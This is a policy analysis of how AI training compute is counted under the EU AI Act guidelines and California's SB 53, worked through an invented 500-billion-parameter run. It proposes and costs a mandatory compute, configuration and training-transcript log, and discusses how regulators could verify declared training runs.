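The developer trains its model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly that of NVIDIA's H100, and the run averages 40% of that peak. This percentage is the run's utilisation. The hardware formula multiplies the four figures:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The result is about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

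The architecture formula starts from the model and its data instead:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six. The invented model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 20.5 trillion tokens, so this formula also gives about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

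Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the architecture formula should include only the active parameters. If the invented model had 2 trillion parameters but used 500 billion for each token, a developer that entered the full 2 trillion would get 2.5 × 10^26, four times the correct figure. The European Commission's guidelines offer the short formula only for some large language models that use all their parameters. For others, a developer can multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

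The usual mistake with the hardware formula is entering the wrong peak speed. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same chip has more than one peak. An engineer who measured 40% utilisation against the 16-bit peak and then entered the 8-bit peak would double the total to 1.2 × 10^26. The number format does not otherwise affect the count, because the EU guidelines count operations equally regardless of the length of the numbers.

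The architecture formula also leaves out some of the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. Erben and colleagues calculated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with this formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed one.

### When two estimates agree too easily

Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap between them would prompt questions. In 23 cases where both were available, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For a developer close to a threshold, a gap that large could determine whether the law applies.

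Their study proposes averaging the two figures, but its main text specifies the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the figures differ. If one method gave 8.5 × 10^25 and the other 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean would be just above 10^26 and the harmonic mean just below it. The Commission avoided this problem by letting providers use either method, but a provider can then choose the one that gives the lower figure.

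Close agreement between the two totals is not always good evidence that they are correct. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If a developer puts that percentage into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out, leaving six times parameters times tokens. The two totals will then match even if the developer has misstated the size of its model.

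A utilisation figure from the chips' performance counters would be a better check, but it includes work that the rules exclude. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results and recalculate them later. If the invented developer repeated every forward pass, its chips would perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The counters would show 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, and the developer would have to subtract 2 × 10^25 to get the figure to report under the EU guidelines.

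### The later stages

After pre-training, the hypothetical developer spent 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also spent 3 × 10^25 FLOP generating synthetic data (text written by an AI model for use in training) and has kept that data private.

| Stage of the invented run | FLOP | Running total | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
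|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.2 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Counted | Not mentioned |

The run therefore crosses 10^26 only if the synthetic data counts.

These proportions would have been unusual a few years ago. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting the AI Act. Erben and colleagues put one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B at about 1% of its pre-training compute, but they cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. The invented developer's reinforcement learning makes up a similar share of its total compute before synthetic data is counted.

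Reinforcement learning is also harder to count. The model generates answers and then learns from them, and a developer that applied the architecture formula only to the learning would miss the compute used to generate the answers. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

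### Synthetic data under European and American law

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, this includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore tells providers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible.

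Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but the law does not mention synthetic data.

The narrower reading, which leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic data, seems more likely to prevail, though no court appears to have ruled on the question. Everything on the law's list changes the model itself, and generating text does not. The California Legislature also passed SB 53 a year after the EU published Recital 111, so it had an example of how to include synthetic data and did not follow it. A regulator could still argue that the list is not exhaustive, because the law says only that the total "shall include" these things. The regulator could add that the developer generated the data solely to train this model, which might be much weaker without it. On the narrower reading,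 the invented developer's total is 7.8 × 10^25, which puts it outside SB 53.

Much the same question about what training includes arises under New York's similar law and the federal FRONTIER bill.

Reinforcement learning can be hard to distinguish from synthetic data generation. A developer might have its model write ten answers to each problem, save the best and fine-tune the model on them. It could classify generating the answers as reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, or as synthetic data generation, which it probably does not. Erben and colleagues suggest a better test, under which computation counts if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Answers that a model writes for its own next round of training would usually count, but a general collection of textbook exercises would not.

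In Europe, the hypothetical run is far above the 10^25 threshold however the developer counts it, but a run a tenth of the size would raise the same problem. That run would total 7.8 × 10^24 without the synthetic data and 1.08 × 10^25 with it. The provider would have to notify the Commission only because the guidelines include that data.

### What the EU guidelines count and leave out

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The exceptions are narrower than they appear, and some are hard to apply.

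Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples they reject. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. In the invented case, this rule could determine whether the developer exceeds the threshold under a law that used the EU's counting method and a threshold of 10^26. If the developer kept a tenth of its synthetic data, its total would be 8.1 × 10^25 counting only that tenth, but 1.08 × 10^26 with the rejected samples included.

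But the guidelines exclude compute used for failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. Suppose the developer generated its data in ten equal batches and used only one. It could call the other nine failed experiments and exclude them. An inspector might count them as rejected samples, because the developer had to generate all ten to find the good one. The guidelines do not explain how to distinguish failed experiments from rejected samples. The developer's notes from the time would be the best evidence, particularly if they showed what each batch was for.

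The exception for public data is odd too. The European Commission justifies it because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, which makes sense for a company that downloads text from the internet. But a developer that published its own synthetic data could apparently leave out the compute it had spent generating it. The invented developer's total would fall back to 7.8 × 10^25 with no change to the model. Few companies may try this, since they would have to publish valuable data to avoid a safety law, but the guidelines don't specify how early the data must be public.

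If a provider builds a model by merging or averaging the weights of several others, it must count the compute used to train all of them. Suppose a provider spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on a base model, trains two copies of it for a further 3.5 × 10^25 each, and averages the results. Each copy has a total of 7.5 × 10^25. The merged model's total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the provider counts the base once, or 1.5 × 10^26 if it counts the base twice. Erben and colleagues advise counting a shared base once, but the EU guidelines do not address this.

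Adding up the compute used to train each part of a merged model can overstate what the model can do. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts. The sum is 10^26, but they recommend using the largest single figure, 10^25, because the combined model mostly draws on abilities that its parts already had. They concede that developers could exploit this by hiding compute in the smaller parts. The Commission's approach of adding the figures up is harder to evade, but it covers some models whose totals overstate their abilities.

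In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a "parent". The guidelines do not count the compute used to train the parent. This exception matters because a student can inherit much of the ability of a parent that took ten times as much compute to train. The guidelines do not clearly exclude the compute the parent uses to write examples for the student. That looks like ordinary synthetic data generation, so it probably counts if the examples are private.

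The remaining exceptions are easier to defend. Providers may leave out the recomputation that saves memory, because it has no effect on the finished model. They may also leave out safety tests, because counting them might give a provider close to a threshold a reason to cut them. Exploratory research is exempt if it helps only by teaching the staff something, such as a more efficient training method.

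The European Commission's April 2025 draft of these rules, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), already counted synthetic data and acknowledged that developers may generate several outputs to get one good one, but it did not expressly tell providers to count the rejected ones. It let providers make reasonable estimates when they had bought the data or generated it with another company's model, partly because they might not know the rejection rate. The final counting rules contain no such provision, so these providers have to rely on the general error margin.

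The European Commission does not seem to have revised its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but the content it describes matches the July 2025 text. A copy of the Commission's website from August 2026 shows no revision.

### The 30% error margin

Under the EU guidelines, a provider may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore claiming only that the true total is between about 5.5 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, and the upper end of that range is above the 10^25 threshold. The range for any other reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP also extends above the threshold.

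The margin applies to the estimate and does not raise the legal threshold. A model that took 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP to train is still above the Act's threshold, and its provider must notify the Commission once it learns the true figure. But the Commission would struggle to justify fining a provider for an honest estimate that met the Commission's standard of accuracy.

A less honest provider might treat the margin as permission to choose between estimates. Suppose its hardware records give 1.01 × 10^25 and a rougher method gives 7.8 × 10^24. Read literally, the guidelines may allow it to report the lower figure, because it believes that figure is within 30% of the true value. That would defeat the purpose of the margin, which is to allow for real difficulty in making precise estimates. The provider would find it hard to justify the lower figure if it had recorded both results in the documentation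 called for under the guidelines.

The April 2025 draft accepted approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%. That was probably too strict, since even the short formula's error for Llama 3.1 405B was larger. The guidelines allow 30%, both before and after the run. The Commission justified the wider margin partly because providers may have to make estimates before training is complete, when they can't know the final running time or utilisation. This is a good reason for a wide margin before the run, but a margin of about 10% would be more appropriate afterwards, when the developer has its records.

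SB 53 sets no error margin and prescribes no method for counting compute. The true total could be 30% higher than the hypothetical developer's figure of 7.8 × 10^25, or 1.01 × 10^26, even without the synthetic data. If the state sued, the court would have to decide which estimate to believe.

### The dispute over what to count

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out the counting method that the largest developers prefer. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants to count little besides the operations that produced the final model.

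| Work | EU guidelines | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, with rejected samples | No specific advice | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Training weights that are later merged | Count | Count if the developer then trains the combined model further | Count, with a shared base counted once |
| Failed experiments and abandoned branches | Leave out if they only taught the staff something | Leave out | Leave out |
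| Training the parent model in distillation | Leave out | No specific advice | Leave out |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | No specific advice |

The Forum reasons that compute is a proxy for capability, so work that adds nothing to the model's capability should not count. If a developer trains one version of a model, abandons it and starts again, the first attempt does not make the final model more dangerous. A narrow count is also easier to produce, and developers are more likely to have the figures because all the work took place on hardware they control.

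The Forum would also have developers report only the best variant of each base model every six months. This would save a lot of paperwork, but the variant that does best on general tests may not be the most dangerous, so one with extra training in biology or hacking could go unreported.

Some researchers want to count all compute that contributed to the final system, including compute used for parent models and synthetic data. They worry that under a narrow rule developers can move work from stages that count to stages that don't. A company could use less compute for pre-training and more for distillation or synthetic data, and end up with an equally capable model and a lower official total. Epoch AI similarly says that these methods can use a lot of compute and improve capabilities but often go uncounted. A broad rule would also avoid some disputes over labels, such as whether a discarded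 batch was an experiment.

The difference can be large. Suppose the invented developer had also spent 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on abandoned pre-training runs. The Forum's method would ignore those runs and give 7.8 × 10^25 before counting synthetic data. A rule that treated them as upstream work would give 1.03 × 10^26, or 1.33 × 10^26 with the synthetic data.

Counting all upstream compute has serious drawbacks, however. If a parent model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a small student model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have a total above that threshold, even if it were far weaker than the parent. If a company distilled ten students from that parent, all ten would cross the threshold. Many developers also could not calculate the total, because they train on text from other companies' models and do not know how much compute those models took. Some text on the public internet comes from AI models too,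 and nobody can trace all of it.

Counting compute broadly makes evasion harder, but the narrow approach also has merit because a large total does not always mean a capable model. The EU's compromise seems a reasonable way to decide who must meet expensive safety duties, although its exception for parent models is too generous. A developer that trains the parent itself knows how much compute it took, and should at least have to disclose that figure alongside the student's total. The case for counting broadly is stronger for recordkeeping. Recording the compute used for a parent model or an abandoned run does not make a model subject to the law, and it lets a regulator see whether developers are moving work into stages that do not count.

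### The choices behind a checkable figure

A total of 7.8 × 10^25 is almost impossible to check on its own, because an inspector who calculates 1.08 × 10^26 cannot tell whether the developer made a mistake or left out the synthetic data. The developer should therefore record a subtotal for each stage, including any stages it excluded from the total, and why it excluded them. An inspector could then recalculate the total under another law's rules or a court's new interpretation of the same law.

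The developer should name the method it used for each subtotal. If it used the hardware formula, it also needs to record the number format used for the peak speed and how it measured utilisation, including whether the measurement covered recomputation. If it used the architecture formula, it should record whether the parameter count includes all parameters or only the active ones. It should also count tokens each time the model trained on them, because repeated data takes as much compute as new data.

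Synthetic data needs its own entry that states which model generated it, how much that model generated, how much the developer kept, and whether the data was public. For merged models, the developer should identify any shared base so that nobody counts its compute twice. The developer should also give an error range for its compute estimate and report any competing estimate it rejected.

A developer that decides what counts as a failed experiment after seeing a total of 1.08 × 10^26 has a reason to classify more experiments as failed. If it writes down its counting rules before the run and dates any later changes, an inspector can see whether a change brought the total below the threshold. The inspector would still need the underlying log to check that the numbers are right.

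## What a mandatory log of compute and configuration would contain

A mandatory log would have three parts: a record of what the chips did (compute), a record of what they were training (configuration), and some of the run's intermediate results (a training transcript). An inspector needs the first two to recalculate the developer's compute total, and the third to test whether those records are true. Developers already produce most of this information for their own use, so a legal duty would mainly require them to keep it unchanged.

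### The compute record

| Field | What it shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each job | When chips worked on the run and when they stood idle | Job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks |
| Serial number and type of each chip | How many chips took part, and their peak speeds | Scheduler and the data centre's inventory |
| Utilisation | How much of the peak speed the run achieved | Chip counters and the training program |
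| Number format | Which peak speed applies | Configuration file |

The log needs an entry for each job because the number of chips can change during a run. The European Commission's guidelines handle this by applying the hardware formula to each period separately and adding up the results. Serial numbers make the count harder to understate because an inspector can compare them with purchase records and ask what any chips missing from the log were doing at the time.

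The readings are easy to collect. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a LessWrong post, notes that NVIDIA's chips already report their power draw, clock speed, temperature and memory use without slowing the work. But the operator controls the software that reports these figures, and the post warns that nobody can currently tell a genuine reading from one that the operator has forged or copied from an earlier run. The compute record is therefore useful for catching honest mistakes but less reliable for detecting fraud.

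A second copy held by someone other than the developer would help. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies already collect much of this data for billing and performance monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centre operators keep a registry of the workloads they run. Neither of these records is independent of the developer if the developer owns the data centre.

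Future chips might generate the record automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a processor attached to each chip would issue a "receipt" with every intermediate result, stating how much computation had gone into it. Adding up the receipts, back to the model's random starting weights, would give the total computation for the finished model. The receipts would also link the computation to a particular model, which a scheduler's list of jobs does not do by itself.

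### The configuration record

| Field | What it shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, with total and active parameters | Operations needed for each token | Model configuration file |
| Tokens processed at each stage, including repeats | How much training took place | Training program's own log |
| Hyperparameters and random seed | The settings needed to repeat a step | Experiment tracker, which stores the settings and results of each run |
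| Code version | Which program ran | Version control system |
| List of datasets and their versions | What the model learned from, including synthetic data | Data preparation system |
| Parent models | Compute inherited from earlier training | Register of saved models |
| Restarts and branches | Which jobs led to the final model | Scheduler and stored checkpoints |

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses, such as how far each step adjusts the model and how much data the model processes at once. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) found that engineers usually logged these settings to help them monitor training, but calculated various measures of fairness without logging them. Developers may likewise keep poor records of matters that interest only a regulator, such as abandoned branches and rejected synthetic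 data, and a legal duty would make the most difference for those records.

An inspector could also check the two records against each other. Suppose the invented developer from the previous section claimed to have trained on half as many tokens as it really did. Its 20,000 chips would still have run for 90 days, so the claim would imply a utilisation of about 20% instead of 40%. Erben and colleagues put 20% at the bottom of the range they consider typical for large models, and an inspector would want to know why utilisation was so low.

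Restarts and branches are probably the easiest field to overlook. Suppose the developer splits its chips into two equal groups after day 60, trains two versions of the model for another 30 days, and releases the better one. The chips perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in all, but only 5.1 × 10^25 goes into the released version. An inspector with only chip records could not separate the two totals or tell whether the developer had really abandoned the other branch.

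For each job, the log would record a hash of the weights the job loaded and another of the weights it saved. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If one job starts from the weights that another job saved, the hashes match, so an inspector can trace a model back through all the jobs that produced it.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how a developer could disguise one long run as several short ones by reporting each stretch of training as a new run, "initialized" with the weights the last one produced. To make this harder, Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights of every run from a short, known seed, so that an inspector could confirm that they were random.

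*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar record, including the source and licence of each part of the training data, the filtering rules, and enough configuration to reproduce the run. But the minimum record it recommends covers only the history of released checkpoints. A compute log also has to include branches that contributed nothing to a released model, because some developers will disagree with regulators about which branches those are.

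### The training transcript

A developer could write a consistent set of compute and configuration records for a run that never happened. A training transcript makes such fabrication much harder. Shavit defines the transcript as the settings needed to reproduce the run, the training data in the order the model processed it, and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. An inspector can use these to repeat a short part of the training and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

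Many training methods keep running averages, called the optimiser state, that determine the size of the next adjustment to the weights. Shavit notes that a checkpoint should include an optimiser state as well as the weights when the training method has one.

Developers already save checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a chip fails. They have little reason to keep all of them after the run ends, so a legal duty to do so would be expensive.

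### What the log would cost to store

The figures below are this report's own calculations for the hypothetical pre-training run, which trains a 500-billion-parameter model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. They assume storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a round figure chosen for illustration.

| Part of the log | Calculation | Size | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute record | 100 bytes per chip per minute | 260 gigabytes | $60 |
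| Configuration record | Settings, code and file lists (generous guess) | 10 gigabytes | $2 |
| Training data in order | 20.5 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each | 82 terabytes | $20,000 |
| Checkpoints, weights only | 360 checkpoints at 2 bytes per parameter | 360 terabytes | $86,000 |
| Checkpoints with optimiser state | 360 checkpoints at 12 bytes per parameter | 2.2 petabytes | $520,000 |
| Hashes of the checkpoints | 360 hashes of 32 bytes | 12 kilobytes | Almost nothing |

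The number of checkpoints comes from saving one every six hours. The 12 bytes for each weight include four for a more precise copy of the weight and four for each of two running averages. Logging reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation would add to these figures.

The compute and configuration records take up so little space that storage is hardly an argument against keeping them. Even taking a reading every second instead of every minute would produce only about 16 terabytes of data. Storage is a bigger concern for checkpoints, which take up roughly 8,000 times as much space as the compute record when they include the optimiser state.

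At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $86 million. Storing the transcript for ten years would add about 1% to that for the weights alone, or 6% with the optimiser state. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. An overhead of 6% is close enough to the lower figure to be tolerable for a very large run, though companies would certainly complain.

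A developer could cut storage costs by three-quarters by saving a checkpoint only once a day. But a check that repeats the training between two checkpoints would then take 480,000 chip-hours instead of 120,000, and cost about $960,000 instead of $240,000.

Keeping a random sample would be better. The developer would give the regulator the hashes of all 360 checkpoints, and the regulator would choose 20 neighbouring pairs for the developer to keep. Storing those 40 checkpoints with their optimiser state would cost about $58,000 a year. The developer would have to save every checkpoint properly because it would not know in advance which pairs the regulator would choose. However, nobody could later test a part of the run outside the sample.

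### What existing rules already require

The EU comes closest to requiring such a log. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must prepare. Erben and colleagues quote the list as including "the computational resources used to train the model", the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and known or estimated energy use.

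The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) turns this into a form. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's page on the code, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Both must still meet Annex XI's requirements another way.

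SB 1047 would instead have put duties on companies that rent out computers. Under the California Legislature's later text, an operator whose customer used enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose, along with the internet address and time of each access. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, keep the records for seven years, and give them to the Attorney General on request.

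| Information | EU documentation form | SB 1047's cluster records |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | Total days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | Times of customer access only |
| Utilisation and number format | No separate field | No |
| Parameters | Total, to two significant figures | No |
| Training data | Size, to two significant figures | No |
| Hyperparameters and code version | General description of the training process | No |
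| Parent models | Only general-purpose models already on the market | No |
| Restarts, branches and checkpoints | No | No |
| Customer's identity and purpose | No | Yes |
| Retention | 10 years after the model goes on the market | 7 years |

The EU form is useful for describing a model, but it allows too much rounding to be a good check on compute. The hypothetical developer used 1.8 million chip-days for pre-training and could enter this as 2 million. An inspector would know only that the true figure was between 1.5 and 2.5 million. At 40% utilisation, that range corresponds to 5.1 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

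The data field has a similar problem, because providers enter the size of the dataset rather than the number of tokens processed. If the developer had made four passes over a dataset of about 5.1 trillion tokens, it could enter 5.1 trillion. An inspector who used that figure in the architecture formula would get 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the correct total. The developer might mention the repeats in its description of the training process, but there is no separate field for them.

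Providers also don't need to have the documentation ready until they put the model on the market, which may be months after training ends. They must protect it from "unintended alterations", a phrase that does not obviously cover deliberate ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years, but this does not fill the gaps in the compute record.

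SB 1047's cluster rule would have missed many large runs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it applied only to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. The hypothetical developer's 20,000 chips have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^19. At 40% utilisation they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 146 days, so a customer could have trained a covered model in under five months on a cluster outside the rule. The rule also covered only customers' use of clusters, so it would not have applied to a developer training in its own data centre.

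### Which runs to log

The logging threshold has to be lower than the legal threshold because the log is most useful for runs that end up slightly below the legal one. If the two were the same, the duty would apply only to developers that already accepted they were over the legal threshold.

Half the legal threshold, the proportion the Environmental Protection Agency uses for air pollution records, would be a simple trigger for logging but too high. The hypothetical cluster takes 73 days to perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the US threshold, so a developer that planned a 60-day run and then extended it would have no duty to log until it changed its plan. By then it might have discarded records of the early weeks. One-tenth of the legal threshold, or 10^25 FLOP in the United States, would be safer because the cluster reaches it in about 15 days.

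Developers should have to start logging on the first day of any run they expect to pass the logging threshold, or as soon as a smaller run outgrows its plan. The compute total should include parent models, synthetic data and abandoned branches, even if the safety law excludes them. Otherwise a developer could divide a run into parts that each fall below the threshold and log none of them.

In the EU, one-tenth of the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP. The Commission already uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as its main indication that a model is general-purpose and needs documentation under Annex XI. A detailed log could therefore build on documentation that providers of models above 10^24 FLOP should already have, although the Act exempts some open-source models from this requirement.

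Old logs would also be valuable if lawmakers lowered the legal threshold, because regulators would then need records of runs that were well below the old one when they took place. In *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission describes the 10^25 figure as under review.

The full transcript could be required only for runs above half the legal threshold, since it costs much more to keep than the other two records. Shavit's scheme would require transcripts for small runs too, because an inspector who finds a fragment of a model on a chip can't otherwise tell whether it came from a small run or a large one. That is a good reason if inspectors take random samples from chips, but no current law provides for this, so for now the saving seems worth the weaker check. A developer that understated its compute to avoid keeping a transcript would still have to falsify the other two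 records.

### When entries become fixed

A developer should settle its plan before training begins. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has a final configuration and committed computing resources between a few days and two weeks before the start. It can then record the chips and utilisation it expects, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the rules it will use to count compute.

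The developer can then lodge a hash of the plan with the regulator. This hash commitment reveals nothing about the plan's contents, but if the developer later produces a different plan, the hashes won't match. Short entries can be guessed, however. A parameter count rounded to two figures has only a few hundred plausible values, and anyone could hash them all and see which one matched. The developer should therefore add a long random number to the entry before hashing it and keep that number with the log.

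During the run, the developer could submit one hash a day covering that day's records and the previous day's hash. The developer could not then change the records for day 12 without changing every hash from that day onwards. Ninety days of hashes take up less than 3 kilobytes. Daily entries would also suit continuous training, which has no clear beginning or end and which Erben and colleagues expect to become more common.

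A developer cannot fix every log entry in advance. In reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training data, so Shavit doubts that a developer could commit to the data at the start. The developer could instead fix the settings beforehand and add the data day by day.

Hash commitments prevent later changes to an entry, but they do not ensure that the original entry is true. A developer that uses 20,000 chips but reports 10,000 on the first day can lodge a valid hash of the false figure. But it would have to decide to lie at the outset, before knowing how close the final total would be to the threshold. That should deter a company that might otherwise adjust its records after an unwelcome result.

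Records made after a training run are a poor substitute for records made during it. Providers of models released before August 2025 may no longer have some information about their training data. The European Commission allows them to explain what is missing, since no one can recreate it.

### Who holds the log, and for how long

The developer should keep the log and lodge its hashes with the regulator. This keeps commercial secrets out of government computers. It would also tell the regulator that a large run exists, even if the developer believed it was below the legal threshold, provided the developer complied with the logging rule.

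Companies also fail, merge and lose files. Keeping an encrypted copy of the compute and configuration records with an independent custodian would guard against their loss, and storing it would cost about $60 a year for the invented run. If the chips are rented, the cloud company should also keep its own record of the jobs, and a rule modelled on SB 1047 could require it to record the customer's identity.

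Ten years is a sensible retention period for the compute and configuration records, and it should run from the end of training. The EU code counts from the release date, but a company may use a model internally for years without releasing it. The developer should keep the records for longer if it still uses the model or anything derived from it, because the original compute may count towards a later model's total.

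The transcript needs a shorter retention period. Keeping it for two years after release, or after training ends for an unreleased model, would give a regulator time to question the developer's classification. If an investigation began, the developer would have to keep everything until it ended.

The EU form is a useful precedent for deciding who may read the log. The AI Office may see the compute total to two significant figures, national authorities see only its order of magnitude, and companies that build on the model see neither. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. The same approach would work for a log. Officials could receive the compute record on request, read the configuration record at the developer's premises, and test the transcript on computers that both sides trust, without taking a copy.

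### Secrets, theft and small developers

Developers have reason to worry about all three layers. Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that even expected training dates and compute can help competitors guess a company's costs and release plans. The configuration record is more sensitive, since a rival could copy the design and the choice of data, and the transcript contains the model itself.

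Belfield proposes publishing some information and sharing the rest only with governments. A sealed log would reveal even less. The developer would encrypt it, file the hashes, and decrypt the relevant part only when the regulator formally requested it. A developer could claim to have lost the key, so the law would have to treat that claim as a failure to keep the log, much as Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

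Sealed checkpoints can still be stolen. A developer already has to guard its finished model, and keeping hundreds of checkpoints gives thieves more targets. A checkpoint from late in pre-training would be attractive to them because it has most of the final model's abilities and none of the later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. This is the best argument for keeping only a sample, storing it offline and deleting it after two years. The argument does not apply to the other two records, because neither contains any weights.

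Logging would place only a modest burden on small developers. On the invented chips, a run at the proposed American logging threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million to rent. Its compute record would be about 42 gigabytes and would fit on a cheap memory stick. A small company might need help with the hashing and the format, which a regulator could provide as free software. The EU threshold would be a tenth of the American one, but a run of that size would still cost about $1.4 million, so most university projects and start-ups would never reach it.

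## Checking the record of a declared training run

A log helps a regulator only if someone can test whether it is true. A false log for the invented pre-training run might show 90 days of training when the developer's 20,000 chips really trained the model for 130. Counting reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, the true total is about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American threshold, while the log's total is 7.8 × 10^25. Ordinary bookkeeping could reveal the 40 missing days, but finding out what the chips did then takes technical checks, most of which are still experimental.

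### Comparing the log with other records

An inspector would probably start by calculating the total compute twice, once from the chips and their running time and once from the model's architecture and the number of tokens. If the developer shortened the running time in the log but forgot to change the number of tokens, the results would differ by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues found an average gap of about that size between the two methods, so the inspector would have reason to ask about the difference, but it would prove very little. If the developer also cut the tokens in proportion, the results would agree.

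The scheduler, the electricity meter and any cloud invoices could still reveal the missing time.

| Record | What it would show for the missing 40 days | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Work on 20,000 chips that the log does not mention | Whether the job's name is honest |
| Electricity meter | About 13 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, at 700 watts each | Which program was running |
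| Cloud invoice, if the chips are rented | About $38 million, at $2 per chip-hour | What the customer did with the chips |

The developer could reply that the chips were running another job. The inspector could then ask for that job's records. If the chips were being used to answer customers' questions, for example, the developer should have matching traffic and revenue.

Training and answering questions load the chips differently, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to classify work from power readings when a government is trying to hide it. Temporary access to the developer's code would help, because inspectors could record the power readings of known jobs on the same machines. According to the same study, interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective.

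By late 2026 a few outsiders had enough access to ask such questions. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can redact narrow passages of their reports but cannot block the reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations, each limited to an agreed scope. None of these evaluators appears to have published a check of a training run's compute. Someone with an employee's access could probably read the scheduler's records. But both companies granted access voluntarily, and a company trying to stay below a threshold would have little reason to do the same.

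### Fingerprints on the chips

Shavit proposed a way to find out what the chips were really doing. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into a chip pauses it briefly and copies the model weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, which serves as a fingerprint, or sends the hash to a server that the inspector trusts.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for each run and gives the inspector hashes of it.
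3. The inspector chooses chips at random from a list of those the developer owns. For each one, the inspector checks the serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For every hash, the developer must identify the transcript that accounts for those weights.
5. Both sides repeat short segments of that transcript's training, on computers they both trust, to see whether the result matches the recorded weights.

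In the hypothetical case, if a chip had stored a hash of the weights on day 110, that hash would be evidence of training missing from the log. The developer would have to produce the missing part of the transcript or fabricate another training history that leads to exactly those weights.

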